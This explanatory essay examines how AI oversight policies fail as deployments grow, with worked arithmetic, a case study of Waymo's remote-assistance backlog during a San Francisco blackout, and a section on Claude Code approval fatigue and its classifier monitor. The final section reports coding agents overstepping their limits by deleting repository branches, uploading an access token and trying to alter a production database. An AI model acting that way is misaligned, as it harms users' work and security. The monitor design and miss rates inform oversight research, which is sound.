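# How AI safety policies become wrong as a deployment grows

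## Why an unchanged safety policy can stop working

A bank that screens payments with a machine-learning model, or a retailer whose AI agent issues refunds, needs rules about what the system may do by itself, what raises an alarm and what a person must check. Such rules are called oversight policies. Organisations tend to write them early, based on the results of a pilot, which is a limited first deployment with few users and attentive staff. The system then takes on more customers, other regions and new tasks, while the policy stays the same.

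A safety policy can stop working even if nobody changes it, because it was right only for the conditions of the pilot. Practitioners already face this problem. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, lists scaling human monitoring alongside rapid rollouts as a barrier to good oversight. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the robotaxi company Waymo said it was refining protocols from its early deployment to match its current scale.

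### What a rule takes for granted

Most deployments combine three common forms of oversight policy. An automation rule sets which actions the system may take without asking, such as refunds of up to $50. A threshold is the score or criterion at which the system flags a case, blocks it or passes it to a person. A review requirement means that a person must look at every case or a sample of them.

Each form depends on facts about the deployment that aren't stated in the rule. The $50 cap is sensible if wrong refunds are rare and customers don't set out to exploit it. Both conditions may hold for a thousand invited pilot users but not for a million members of the public.

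A threshold depends on a judgement about how harmful each kind of error is. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), a paper on medical classifiers, expresses the relative harm of false alarms and missed cases as a single number, which determines the threshold. If a missed case is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the system should flag anything with more than a 1% chance of being bad. If the organisation later uses the same system for payments ten times as large, a miss costs more and the old threshold is too lenient, even if the scores are still accurate.

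A review requirement assumes that enough people are available and that they catch the errors in the cases they review. *READY or Not* (2026), an analysis of when companies can rely on AI agents, explicitly assumes a success rate for human review. Lowering that rate from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases that needed human review by 23 percentage points, to 76%. Of the 496 policies in the analysis, 311 then required review of every case, which amounts to not deploying the agent.

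A validity condition is an assumption that must hold for a policy to work as intended, such as a maximum daily volume, a minimum share of bad cases or a minimum number of trained reviewers. Organisations rarely write these conditions into the policy, even though it depends on them as much as on its wording.

*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes that organisations approve a use of AI only at a stated operating scope, meaning the authority, volume, environment, users and human checking under which the system runs. When the scope changes, someone has to check which of the old evidence still applies. Under these rules, results from a pilot in which a person approved every action never count in favour of a version that acts alone. Results from a lower volume count only if the organisation has stated and evaluated a reason they should carry over, and then only up to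 a sixfold increase. The sixfold limit is a prototype setting that isn't based on field data, but many expansions would exceed it.

### A filter that does exactly what it did before

Suppose a filter catches 95% of bad cases and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. In the pilot it screens 10,000 cases, of which 5% are bad (the prevalence). It flags 475 of the 500 bad cases and 95 of the 9,500 good ones, which makes 570 alarms. Of these, 83% are correct, a share called the positive predictive value, or precision. Since most alarms point to real problems, the organisation reasonably decides that a person should read every one.

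The system then opens to the public and handles 1,000,000 cases, of which 0.1% are bad. The unchanged filter flags 950 of the 1,000 bad cases and 1% of the 999,000 good ones, which is 9,990. About 9% of its 10,940 alarms are correct, so a reviewer now has to open eleven or twelve to find one real problem.

For a prevalence *p*, a catch rate *s* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the general relation is:

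positive predictive value = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is small, nearly all cases are good, and a small fraction of a very large number swamps the true catches. Two things changed in the example, however, and they do different damage. Changing them one at a time gives the following expected numbers:

| Situation | Cases | Prevalence | Alarms | Share correct | Bad cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
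| Pilot | 10,000 | 5% | 570 | 83% | 25 |
| Only volume rises | 1,000,000 | 5% | 57,000 | 83% | 2,500 |
| Only prevalence falls | 10,000 | 0.1% | about 109 | 9% | fewer than 1 |
| Both change | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 10,940 | 9% | 50 |

A smaller share of alarms is correct because prevalence has fallen, and reviewers have more alarms to check because volume has risen. At five minutes per alarm, review took 48 hours in the pilot and takes 912 hours in the expanded system. Reviewers used to spend six minutes for each real problem they found, and now they spend almost an hour. If an organisation wants at least half of its alarms to be correct, the formula implies that this filter is adequate only while prevalence stays above roughly 1%.

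The arithmetic is old, but people can rarely check it against a real detector, because the flagged cases alone don't show which ones are false. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) were able to check it in *Prevalence Determines Precision*. Their detector flagged sudden moves in the price of US stock-index futures as official economic announcements, and official calendars showed which detections were real. They ran it unchanged on three sets of dates. On Federal Reserve meeting days, which always had an announcement, no detections were false. On the first Fridays of the month, where prevalence was 82%, 9% of detections were false. On the middle business days of the month, where prevalence was about 10%, 82% of detections were false. Someone who had tested the detector only on the first two sets, and assumed its precision would stay the same, would have expected about 96% of detections on the third to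 be correct. The actual figure was 18%, and the formula gave 17.7%.

This detector had a high false-alarm rate, 36%, and most safety filters are presumably better. But when nearly every test case is bad, there are hardly any good cases to flag by mistake, so the test gives almost no information about the false-alarm rate. That rate becomes the most important measure once bad cases are rare. Huang and colleagues point out that the labelled cases practitioners have for testing almost always come from sets like this, where bad cases are common.

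The same effect appears with current AI tools. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models detect fabricated references in scientific papers, puts GPT-5.1's positive predictive value at 4% when 2% of references are fabricated, so about 24 of every 25 alarms are false. At a prevalence of 1 to 2%, even the best tool raised four or five false alarms for each true catch. These figures are estimates because the real prevalence of fabricated references is uncertain. The ranking of the tools did not depend on prevalence, so a buyer can correctly choose the best tool in a pilot and still find that its alarms are not worth reading.

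### How the cases themselves can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases an organisation tested a system on and the cases the system now handles. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, distinguishes three kinds, all of which can affect a card fraud filter.

In covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, but the correct answer for any given case stays the same. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020), a survey, gives the example of shopping habits that change with the season while fraudsters' methods stay the same. Honest customers then make purchases that would have been unusual during the pilot, and the false-alarm rate may rise. If it rose from 1% to 3% in the expanded system above, the share of alarms that are correct would fall from 9% to 3%.

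In a shift of prevalence (label shift), the proportion of fraudulent payments changes, but fraudulent and honest payments each look the same as before. This can happen when a bank extends a filter from a few high-risk merchants to all of its customers. The catch rate and the false-alarm rate stay the same, but the positive predictive value and the meaning of the scores change. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on computer-aided detection of early cancer in the oesophagus, lists recalibrating the scores, setting the decision rule and assessing performance as steps that need particular care when prevalence shifts. Recalibration can matter a great deal. If the pilot model correctly rated a payment as 80% likely to be fraudulent when prevalence was 5%, a payment with identical features is only about 7% likely to be fraudulent at a prevalence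 of 0.1%. Without recalibration, a rule that blocks every payment scoring above 80% would block mostly honest customers near that threshold.

In concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes. For example, a string of tiny online purchases may once have meant a customer was buying songs, but now means a thief is testing stolen card numbers. According to the fraud survey, this kind of shift appears more often than the others in the literature on card fraud. It is also the hardest to notice from the inputs. The textbook chapter describes the extreme case, in which every correct answer flips while the inputs stay the same. Without fresh labels, nobody could tell that anything had changed.

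Real expansions do not stay within these boundaries. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) defines input drift so that other changes may accompany it, and calls it "pure" only when the relation between input and answer stays the same. Its example is a business whose customer base changes over the years, as usually happens with growth. In the futures data, the detection rate changed along with prevalence. The detector caught 90% of the real announcements on Fed days but only about two thirds of them on the other dates. The 95% and 1% in the worked example are therefore also assumptions, and an organisation that corrects only for prevalence may still be too optimistic.

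### More of the same cases

A growing number of cases can make a policy fail even when the new cases are exactly like the old ones. Policies that require review are the most vulnerable, because the number of cases can grow a hundredfold in a year and the number of trained reviewers generally can't grow that fast.

Srivastava gives an invented example of a refund operation in which 1% of cases are unsafe, each unsafe case that gets through costs $200, and the organisation will tolerate losses of $300,000 a year. Its staff can review 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they see. In a pilot with 300 cases a day, they check everything and the yearly loss is about $33,000. At 1,644 cases a day, the same staff can review just over a third of the cases, containment (the share of unsafe actions stopped before they take effect) falls to 31%, and the loss reaches about $828,000. The users,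 the share of unsafe cases and the cost of an error have not changed either. The pilot could not have exposed this weakness, because at 300 cases a day the loss would have been $219,000 without any review, which is still within the limit. Before expanding, the organisation could use the same inputs to calculate the highest volume at which the policy would keep losses within that limit.

The calculation optimistically assumes that reviewers catch 85% of what they see however busy they are. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives reasons to doubt this. It describes "oversight saturation", in which people start to trust the automated output and stop forming their own view of the task. Repeated requests for approval wear them down until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skills needed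 for checking. Together with the sensitivity figures in *READY or Not*, this suggests a vicious circle in which overload lowers the success rate of review, a lower success rate means more cases need review, and the extra cases add to the overload.

A larger deployment also produces failures that were too rare to appear in the pilot. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this effect from distribution shift, because a small test can miss failures even if its queries come from the same distribution as the deployment's. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 queries. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of showing it, while a deployment with a million queries will produce about ten such answers. A policy based on the test may therefore have no rule for them.

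### What "silent" means

These failures are silent when the rule still runs, the dashboard still reports compliance, and the harm falls where nobody measures.

Conventional software monitoring looks for crashes, delays and error messages. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) note in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that a machine-learning system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its accuracy or safety deteriorates. A dashboard for the filter, for example, might show the share of cases flagged and the share of alarms that staff close on time. After the expansion, the share of cases flagged falls from 5.7% to 1.1%, which looks like an improvement. The share of alarms closed on time can stay at 100% if reviewers handle the extra alarms by spending ten seconds on each. Neither figure shows that the filter has wrongly flagged 9,990 good cases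 and missed 50 bad ones.

Those 50 are much harder to find than the earlier ones. In the pilot, one unflagged case in 377 was bad, so a spot check of a few hundred would probably have found one. After the expansion, only one in almost 20,000 is bad, so an organisation that keeps its spot checks at the old size will most likely find nothing and feel reassured.

Even a valid statistical guarantee can hold for a whole population while failing the group that matters most. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, studied a rule that sorts lung-cancer patients into those it releases without review, those it flags as urgent and those it defers to a doctor. The method guarantees that its prediction includes the true outcome for at least 90% of all patients. But only 23% of the patients studied had the event that doctors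 wanted to foresee. If all the permitted errors, 10% of everyone, fell on that group, they would affect 44% of it, and the guarantee would still hold. If 10% of patients or fewer had the event, the prediction could be wrong for every one of them. These are worst cases, not measured rates. Li and colleagues did see the same mechanism in the actual patient records, though, where correcting the scores for prevalence reduced the review load by releasing more patients, some of whom later had the event.

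Sometimes a system's interventions hide the outcome needed to judge them. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happens often, based on focus groups with 37 practitioners, mostly in banking and online retail. If a hospital treats a patient early because of an alarm, nobody learns whether the patient would have deteriorated without treatment.

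The frequency of silent failures is hard to establish. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) counts a failure as silent if it comes to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, and classifies 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents this way. The sample is small and can include only failures that somebody eventually discovered. The paper's distinction between failures that no available signal could reveal and failures that a missing monitor would have caught is more useful here. The collapse in positive predictive value is of the second kind. Reviewers already decide every day whether alarms were justified, so somebody only has to count their verdicts, provided that they still read the alarms properly. Missed cases take more effort to find because someone has to check what the filter did not flag.

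### Two faults with the same symptoms

A policy may have been wrong from the start, in which case it would have failed a proper test under the pilot's own conditions. The filter in the example, however, worked in the pilot. It is not always clear whether a policy stopped working or was wrong all along. The futures detector had a high false-alarm rate on every set of dates, but the Fed meeting days hid it. The detector worked as a rule for those days, but it was never a good general rule, even without any growth in the deployment.

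The other possibility is that the model has changed. Many organisations rent their models from a provider, which may update them without notice. Bajaj lists these updates separately from shifts in the inputs, but both look the same to the organisation because results get worse even though its staff have changed nothing. An organisation that has kept its pilot cases can tell the two causes apart by running those cases again. If the filter still catches 95% of the bad cases and flags 1% of the good ones, the conditions have changed rather than the model. If the rates differ, the cause is probably the model or the software around it. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so the comparison needs many cases. The 500 bad cases in the pilot above would reveal a fall in the catch rate from 95% to 90% but could easily miss a fall to 94%.

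## Waymo's confirmation requests in the San Francisco blackout

Waymo had an oversight policy that worked in small power cuts but failed in a large one. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune. Many traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's driverless cars waited at intersections for a remote worker to confirm that they could cross. The cars sent more requests than the staff could answer promptly.

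### The rule and its assumptions

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The software may also send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to proceed, according to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in the state. The car then waits for the answer, which makes this a review requirement for some crossings, though not all.

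According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the remote workers, or assistants, respond to specific requests, and the software can reject their advice. They do not drive the cars or watch over them. Waymo introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution during its early deployment and found it effective in smaller outages.

The rule makes sense for a single car, because a wait of a few seconds matters little and a wrong decision to cross could cause a collision. But it works only if an assistant is free soon after the request arrives and the car can stand still until then without doing much harm. Neither condition held during the blackout, because many cars were waiting and the streets were already congested.

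According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a driverless truck run by Aurora must still be able to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if it gets no response. Waymo's cars can find a place to pull over if they lose their connection to the assistants, but in the blackout the connection seems to have worked and the answers were late, so the cars kept waiting.

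Earlier incidents had shown that a stationary car can be a hazard. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) reviewed public reports of driverless cars that stopped when their software was uncertain. They argue that this fallback assumes the surrounding traffic can adapt to a stopped vehicle. In one 2023 case, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. A fleet many times larger can block streets across a whole city.

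### The events of 20 December

Some traffic signals went dark as early as noon, but Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first five hours. At about 3 pm the company began calling cars back to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm confirmation requests rose well above their usual level and answers took longer. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and hurried to park the remaining cars or bring them back. Service resumed the next day, except in small areas that still had no electricity.

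The filing does not explain why the surge in requests began only at 5 pm. The delay means that dark signals alone were not enough to overwhelm the assistants. Presumably, by then the outage had spread, traffic had become more disorderly, or the software's confidence was low more often.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They had 1,593 stoppage events, the Commission's term for when a car stands for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these events, the car then drove on by itself. In the rest, at most 63, staff or others had to retrieve the car, though some of those cars had parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved.

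Waymo pointed out that the 1,593 stops include some caused by congestion, other drivers' erratic behaviour and routine situations such as yielding behind a stationary vehicle, so the total is not a count of cars stuck at dark signals. It also noted that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain the car needed help.

This caveat is fair, but it leaves unknown how many of the stops the confirmation rule caused, which is the most useful number. The rule may have indirectly caused some of the congestion stops, if a car was stuck behind another Waymo that was waiting for an answer. One resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his home. The filing also doesn't give the length of the stops, so a two-minute wait counts the same as a forty-minute one.

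Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings. The rule therefore did little harm at most intersections, and the damage came from the minority of cars that waited too long in a bad place.

At a hearing on 9 January, Waymo's representative conceded that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. He declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets. Waymo voluntarily disclosed both three weeks later.

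### How a backlog grows

When all the assistants are busy, the backlog after *t* minutes is:

backlog = (requests per minute − capacity per minute) × *t*

Capacity is the number of assistants divided by the minutes each request takes. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one assistant for every 43 cars. It has not published the other numbers needed to calculate capacity. In a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, wrote only that the average request receives a response in "a matter of seconds". According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Markey's office, all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

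The following example uses the real figures of 70 assistants and 3,000 cars, but everything else is an assumption. Suppose an assistant needs 30 seconds per request, so the team can handle 140 requests a minute. All 3,000 cars are driving, and each sends one request every 30 minutes, which makes 100 requests a minute and keeps 50 assistants busy on average. If the cars send their requests independently, the number of busy assistants usually stays within about seven of that average, well below 70. Erlang C, the standard formula for such queues, implies that only about one request in 200 has to wait.

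Then the power fails in one city, where 800 of the cars are driving. Each of them now meets a doubtful signal every five minutes, while the other 2,200 cars send requests at the same rate as before. Requests rise to 233 a minute. The backlog grows by 93 a minute at first, then more slowly, because a car waiting at a signal sends no new requests. If all requests go into a single queue, the backlog levels off when the average wait is nearly five minutes. At that point, about 370 of the 800 cars in the blackout are waiting for a free assistant, and so are about 300 cars outside it.

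| Situation | Requests per minute | Capacity per minute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 100 | 140 | About 1 request in 200 waits |
| Blackout | 233 | 140 | Waits rise to nearly five minutes |
| Blackout, but each answer takes 15 seconds | 233 | 280 | No lasting backlog |
| Blackout, but affected cars send a request every 15 minutes | 127 | 140 | Some short waits, no lasting backlog |

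The outcome depends heavily on the assumed handling time. At 15 seconds per request, the same team would get through the blackout without a lasting backlog. The example is also harsher than the real event. It would produce roughly 4,000 waits of more than two minutes within an hour, whereas Waymo counted 1,593 stops of all kinds in eleven hours. Still, it shows that a team with almost no queue on a normal day can become far too small within an hour.

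### Why normal staffing gives little protection

McNamara wrote that Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day, and combines these data with projected trips and mileage to make sure it has enough staff. Such forecasts can account for the evening rush or a busy Saturday, but not easily for a single event that makes hundreds of cars send requests for the same reason. Because those requests are correlated, the calculation that made 70 assistants seem like plenty no longer applies.

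Growth can make this problem worse even if the company keeps ordinary waiting times as short as before. Suppose the fleet in the example grows tenfold, to 30,000 cars. The normal workload rises from 50 busy assistants to 500, but random variation grows only with the square root of the workload, from about 7 to about 22. A team of 563 would therefore be enough to keep waits at least as rare as before, but spare capacity would fall from 40% of the normal workload to 13%. If an event then raised requests by 30%, the large fleet would need 650 assistants, 87 more than it has, while the small fleet would have needed only 65 of its 70.

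Better software may have a similar effect. According to McNamara, improvements have materially reduced the number of requests per mile, and staffing will change accordingly. If the software gets better at everyday problems but stays just as cautious at dark signals, Waymo will need fewer assistants on a normal day but just as many in a blackout.

Blackout requests may also take up more of the assistants' time than ordinary ones. McNamara wrote that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests by themselves before anyone answers. For example, a delivery van that blocks the road may drive away. A signal without power stays dark while the car waits, so the cars probably resolved a much smaller share of requests by themselves on 20 December.

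Daw, Hampshire and Pender studied a version of this problem in *Beyond Safety Drivers* (2019), which models a remote support centre for driverless cars where requests arrive in batches. They wanted to find how many staff would keep the chance of exceeding capacity below a chosen target. Batches had a pronounced effect on performance, and in their analysis the number of staff needed grows in proportion to batch size. Their batches come mainly from software that splits one car's request into many tasks, but they also mention bursts of requests and convoys of cars as causes. They also concluded that remote support needs far fewer people than a safety driver in every car. The two findings are compatible because a shared team saves labour as long as the cars do not all need help at once.

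Staffing for the worst conceivable blackout would leave most of the team idle on most days. A smaller team could handle more requests if each person took several at once. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote operation at road works, found this feasible within limits, although its operators were alert and rested. It suggests that the limit depends less on the operator than on how long a car can be left waiting, which may not be long at a busy intersection without working lights.

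The order in which assistants answer requests can also affect delays. Soon after the blackout, Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that sorting and assigning requests poorly could create "spiraling delays" beyond those caused by the staff shortage alone. He was speculating, and Waymo has not published how it orders its queue. Images from the day showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If the car at the front of a jam is tenth in the queue, the nine cars answered before it may still be stuck behind it.

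### Koopman's charge and Waymo's account

Philip Koopman, a self-driving vehicle safety specialist and professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", because the company could not handle so many robotaxis needing help at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the road.

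Waymo attributed the gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut and the number of disabled traffic lights, and noted that the city had advised residents to stay at home. In its filing, it argued that its cars had recognised inactive signals in the vast majority of situations, and that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the Commission to address in its rulemaking.

Both sides agree that requests surged beyond the capacity to answer them, but they disagree about whether the company should have been prepared. Koopman has the better case, because Waymo did not need to predict the substation fire to calculate how many simultaneous requests its staff could handle. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had called for emergency planning that explicitly covered overwhelmed remote assistants, and in late 2024 an advisory committee of the US Department of Transportation had recommended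 scenario planning for emergencies.

It is less certain how much an earlier suspension would have helped. By Waymo's timeline, Koopman's rule would have suspended service at about 5 pm instead of 5:55 pm. Suspending rides does not clear the streets, though, because each car must still find a place to park or cross more dark signals to reach a depot, and some of Waymo's facilities had no power. An earlier decision would at least have kept cars from starting new trips into the affected area. In the example above, most of the backlog forms in the first 15 minutes, so a company that takes 55 minutes to react cannot prevent it.

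### Two remedies and what they give up

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had made two changes. An internal alert now goes off when requests about non-functioning signals suddenly increase, so staff can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send.

The alert deals with the lack of warning, but it is also an oversight policy, and Waymo will have to revisit its threshold as the fleet grows. A surge in requests that was alarming for 800 cars may be ordinary for 3,000. The alert also helps only if staff know how to respond and have the authority to suspend service.

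The regional marking reduces the number of requests, and in principle it is the more powerful change. In the last row of the table, the affected cars send a third as many requests as before, and the lasting backlog disappears without extra assistants. But when a car no longer sends a request, nobody checks its decision. Waymo says it wants the cars to navigate dark intersections "more decisively", which is desirable only if their decisions are good.

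As a hypothetical example, if the software would wrongly enter an intersection once in 1,000 doubtful crossings and assistants would catch nine in ten of these errors, confirmation would reduce the expected errors in 7,000 such crossings from seven to 0.7. If the software were wrong only once in a million crossings, confirmation would prevent almost no errors in those 7,000 and would still add delay. Waymo has published neither the software's error rate nor the share of errors that assistants catch, so outsiders cannot judge whether the check it removed was useful or redundant.

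A remote assistant's confirmation can also be wrong. Senator Edward J. Markey's office cites a finding by federal crash investigators that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. An overloaded assistant might make such mistakes more often. The best argument for the change is therefore that a late answer from an assistant hurrying through a long queue may be worse than the car's own decision.

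However, police officers directed traffic by hand at some intersections during the blackout. The cars now send fewer requests, but they still have to recognise an officer and follow gestures that may contradict the usual order at a four-way stop. Waymo later had to recall its fleet over the cars' ability to do this.

The city still had concerns after the changes. After gridlock involving Waymo cars during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations, Mayor Daniel Lurie asked for statewide standards for autonomous vehicles during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

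### Freeways, hand signals and floods in November 2026

Waymo had several more problems in November 2026. Most began as driving errors in conditions the software handled badly, but some also involved an oversight decision.

The freeway incidents were driving errors. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, the second such pause of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Nothing in the published accounts suggests that these cars were waiting for a remote assistant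 or that an assistant had approved what they did, so more staff or a better alert would not have kept them out of the closed lanes.

The decision to let the cars back onto freeways, on the other hand, was a matter of oversight. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, filed a recall in June and resumed the rides later in the year. A DMV spokesperson told KQED, for *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, that the November incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions prompted by the events of May. Someone had therefore wrongly judged the corrections sufficient. The DMV now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the restriction. In January, the Commission had asked whether an expansion such as a move onto freeways should require a new attestation, and Waymo opposed that requirement.

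On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, about 50% more than in February. The first recall concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. By the end of the month it had no permanent fix and was keeping the cars off freeways, which limits where they drive but doesn't correct the driving error.

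The second recall concerns intersections where a person directs traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. This was also a driving error, and Waymo completed a software update for it on 6 November. No source connects the collision with the blackout remedies, but the collision shows that the cars could still misjudge the kind of intersection that a blackout creates in large numbers.

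In November, the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into Waymo cars that had illegally driven past stopped school buses. It is examining whether a software update from late 2025 was ineffective, since most of the violations happened after Waymo said the update was in place, according to Claims Journal. These cases look mainly like driving errors, followed by a mistaken belief that the update had fixed the problem. The exception is the case in which an assistant supplied wrong information, because there the human check failed.

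The floods have the most in common with the blackout. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that on 18 November several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams, after which Waymo suspended its service. A car that gets stuck in water has reached a limit of its driving ability, but the rule for when to take the fleet off the road is an oversight rule, the one Koopman had criticised. Waymo said that it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before the pause, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). It acted earlier than in the blackout, but not early enough to keep cars from blocking streets.

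ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped Bay Area rides five days later, before the next storms arrived. The company loses rides on days when the streets might have stayed passable, but a pause doesn't depend on anyone answering a queue of requests. Pausing early works for storms because they can be forecast. A substation fire comes without warning, so in the next blackout Waymo will still depend on its surge alert and on how quickly someone acts on it.

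## Approval prompts in Claude Code

In the San Francisco blackout, there were too few people to answer the cars' requests. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did answer its requests for approval, but many of them had probably stopped reading what they approved.

### One question for each command

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, so a bad command can delete work, leak a password or damage a live database. By default, the agent originally asked for approval before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls this default "purposefully conservative". Users who found the prompts tiresome could confine the agent to a sandbox, which takes effort to configure, or turn off all the prompts, which Anthropic considered unsafe in most situations.

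The agent sometimes did things that nobody wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, lists three examples from the company's incident log: one agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a production database. Anthropic calls such behaviour overeager, because the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. A user who reads the command before it runs can stop such an action.

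Requiring users to approve commands works only if they get few enough prompts to read each one. If every command triggers a prompt, the share of prompts that flag a dangerous command is the same as the share of commands that are dangerous. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, 999 of every 1,000 prompts are false alarms.

As agents improved, the number of prompts rose. Reid and colleagues note that the length of software tasks agents can complete alone has grown rapidly since late 2024, and longer tasks generally need more commands. Some developers also run three or four sessions at once. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the number of important security decisions at dozens or hundreds a day. Answering 200 prompts at 20 seconds each would take more than an hour.

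Users approved 93% of prompts according to the March post, and 97% according to the August announcement. But they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks. Anthropic concludes that many users approve individual commands by reflex, a habit known as approval fatigue.

The approval rate is weak evidence for this on its own, because most requests are probably safe and even a perfect reviewer would approve them. If *p* is the share of dangerous commands, *c* the share of those that users refuse and *f* the share of safe commands that they refuse, then:

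rejection rate = *pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*

A 3% rejection rate could mean that 3% of commands are dangerous and users catch all of them. It could equally mean that 0.1% are dangerous, and that users catch 14% of those and refuse about 3% of the safe ones for other reasons. The 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't show which is true, because rejecting a plan is an ordinary way to edit it. The option is labelled "No, keep planning" and lets the user ask for changes. The rate shows that users read plans and have opinions about them, but not that they should have refused more commands.

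### How users removed the check themselves

Many users also wrote standing permissions, rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one for shell commands, and Anthropic found that this share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

Some of these rules are narrow, such as permission to run a project's tests. But 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command for an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter rule also permits almost everything in practice, because a Python program can delete files, send data to a stranger or start other programs. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the two percentages refer to all active users or only to those with a rule. If they refer to all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule effectively removed the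 check. Otherwise, about half of those with a rule did, or a quarter of all users.

Other users turned off some or all of the prompts. Sixty-two percent had at some point used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

A team can lose oversight without anyone deciding to remove it. A developer who has approved the same Python script 30 times reasonably creates an exception, but the exception also covers every later Python script. The official policy still requires approval for each command. The team can't see the loss of oversight in the approval rate, which includes only the prompts that still appear.

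The rejection rate fell from 7% to 3% between the two reports. If standing permissions mostly remove routine requests, the remaining requests should be more questionable on average, and attentive users should reject a larger share of them. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, although better models may also have made fewer bad requests.

### A classifier in place of the user

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second language model, the classifier, decides whether an action may run. File reads and edits inside the project folder mostly skip this check, because version control lets the user review and undo the edits. Shell commands, web requests and actions outside the project generally go to the classifier.

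In the original design, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, tuned to block when in doubt. It examines an action at greater length only if the quick check flags it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous. It also doesn't receive the results of commands, where an attacker could hide instructions. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the approval prompts return.

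In the March tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, which the company counted as false alarms. It also missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The quick check alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones.

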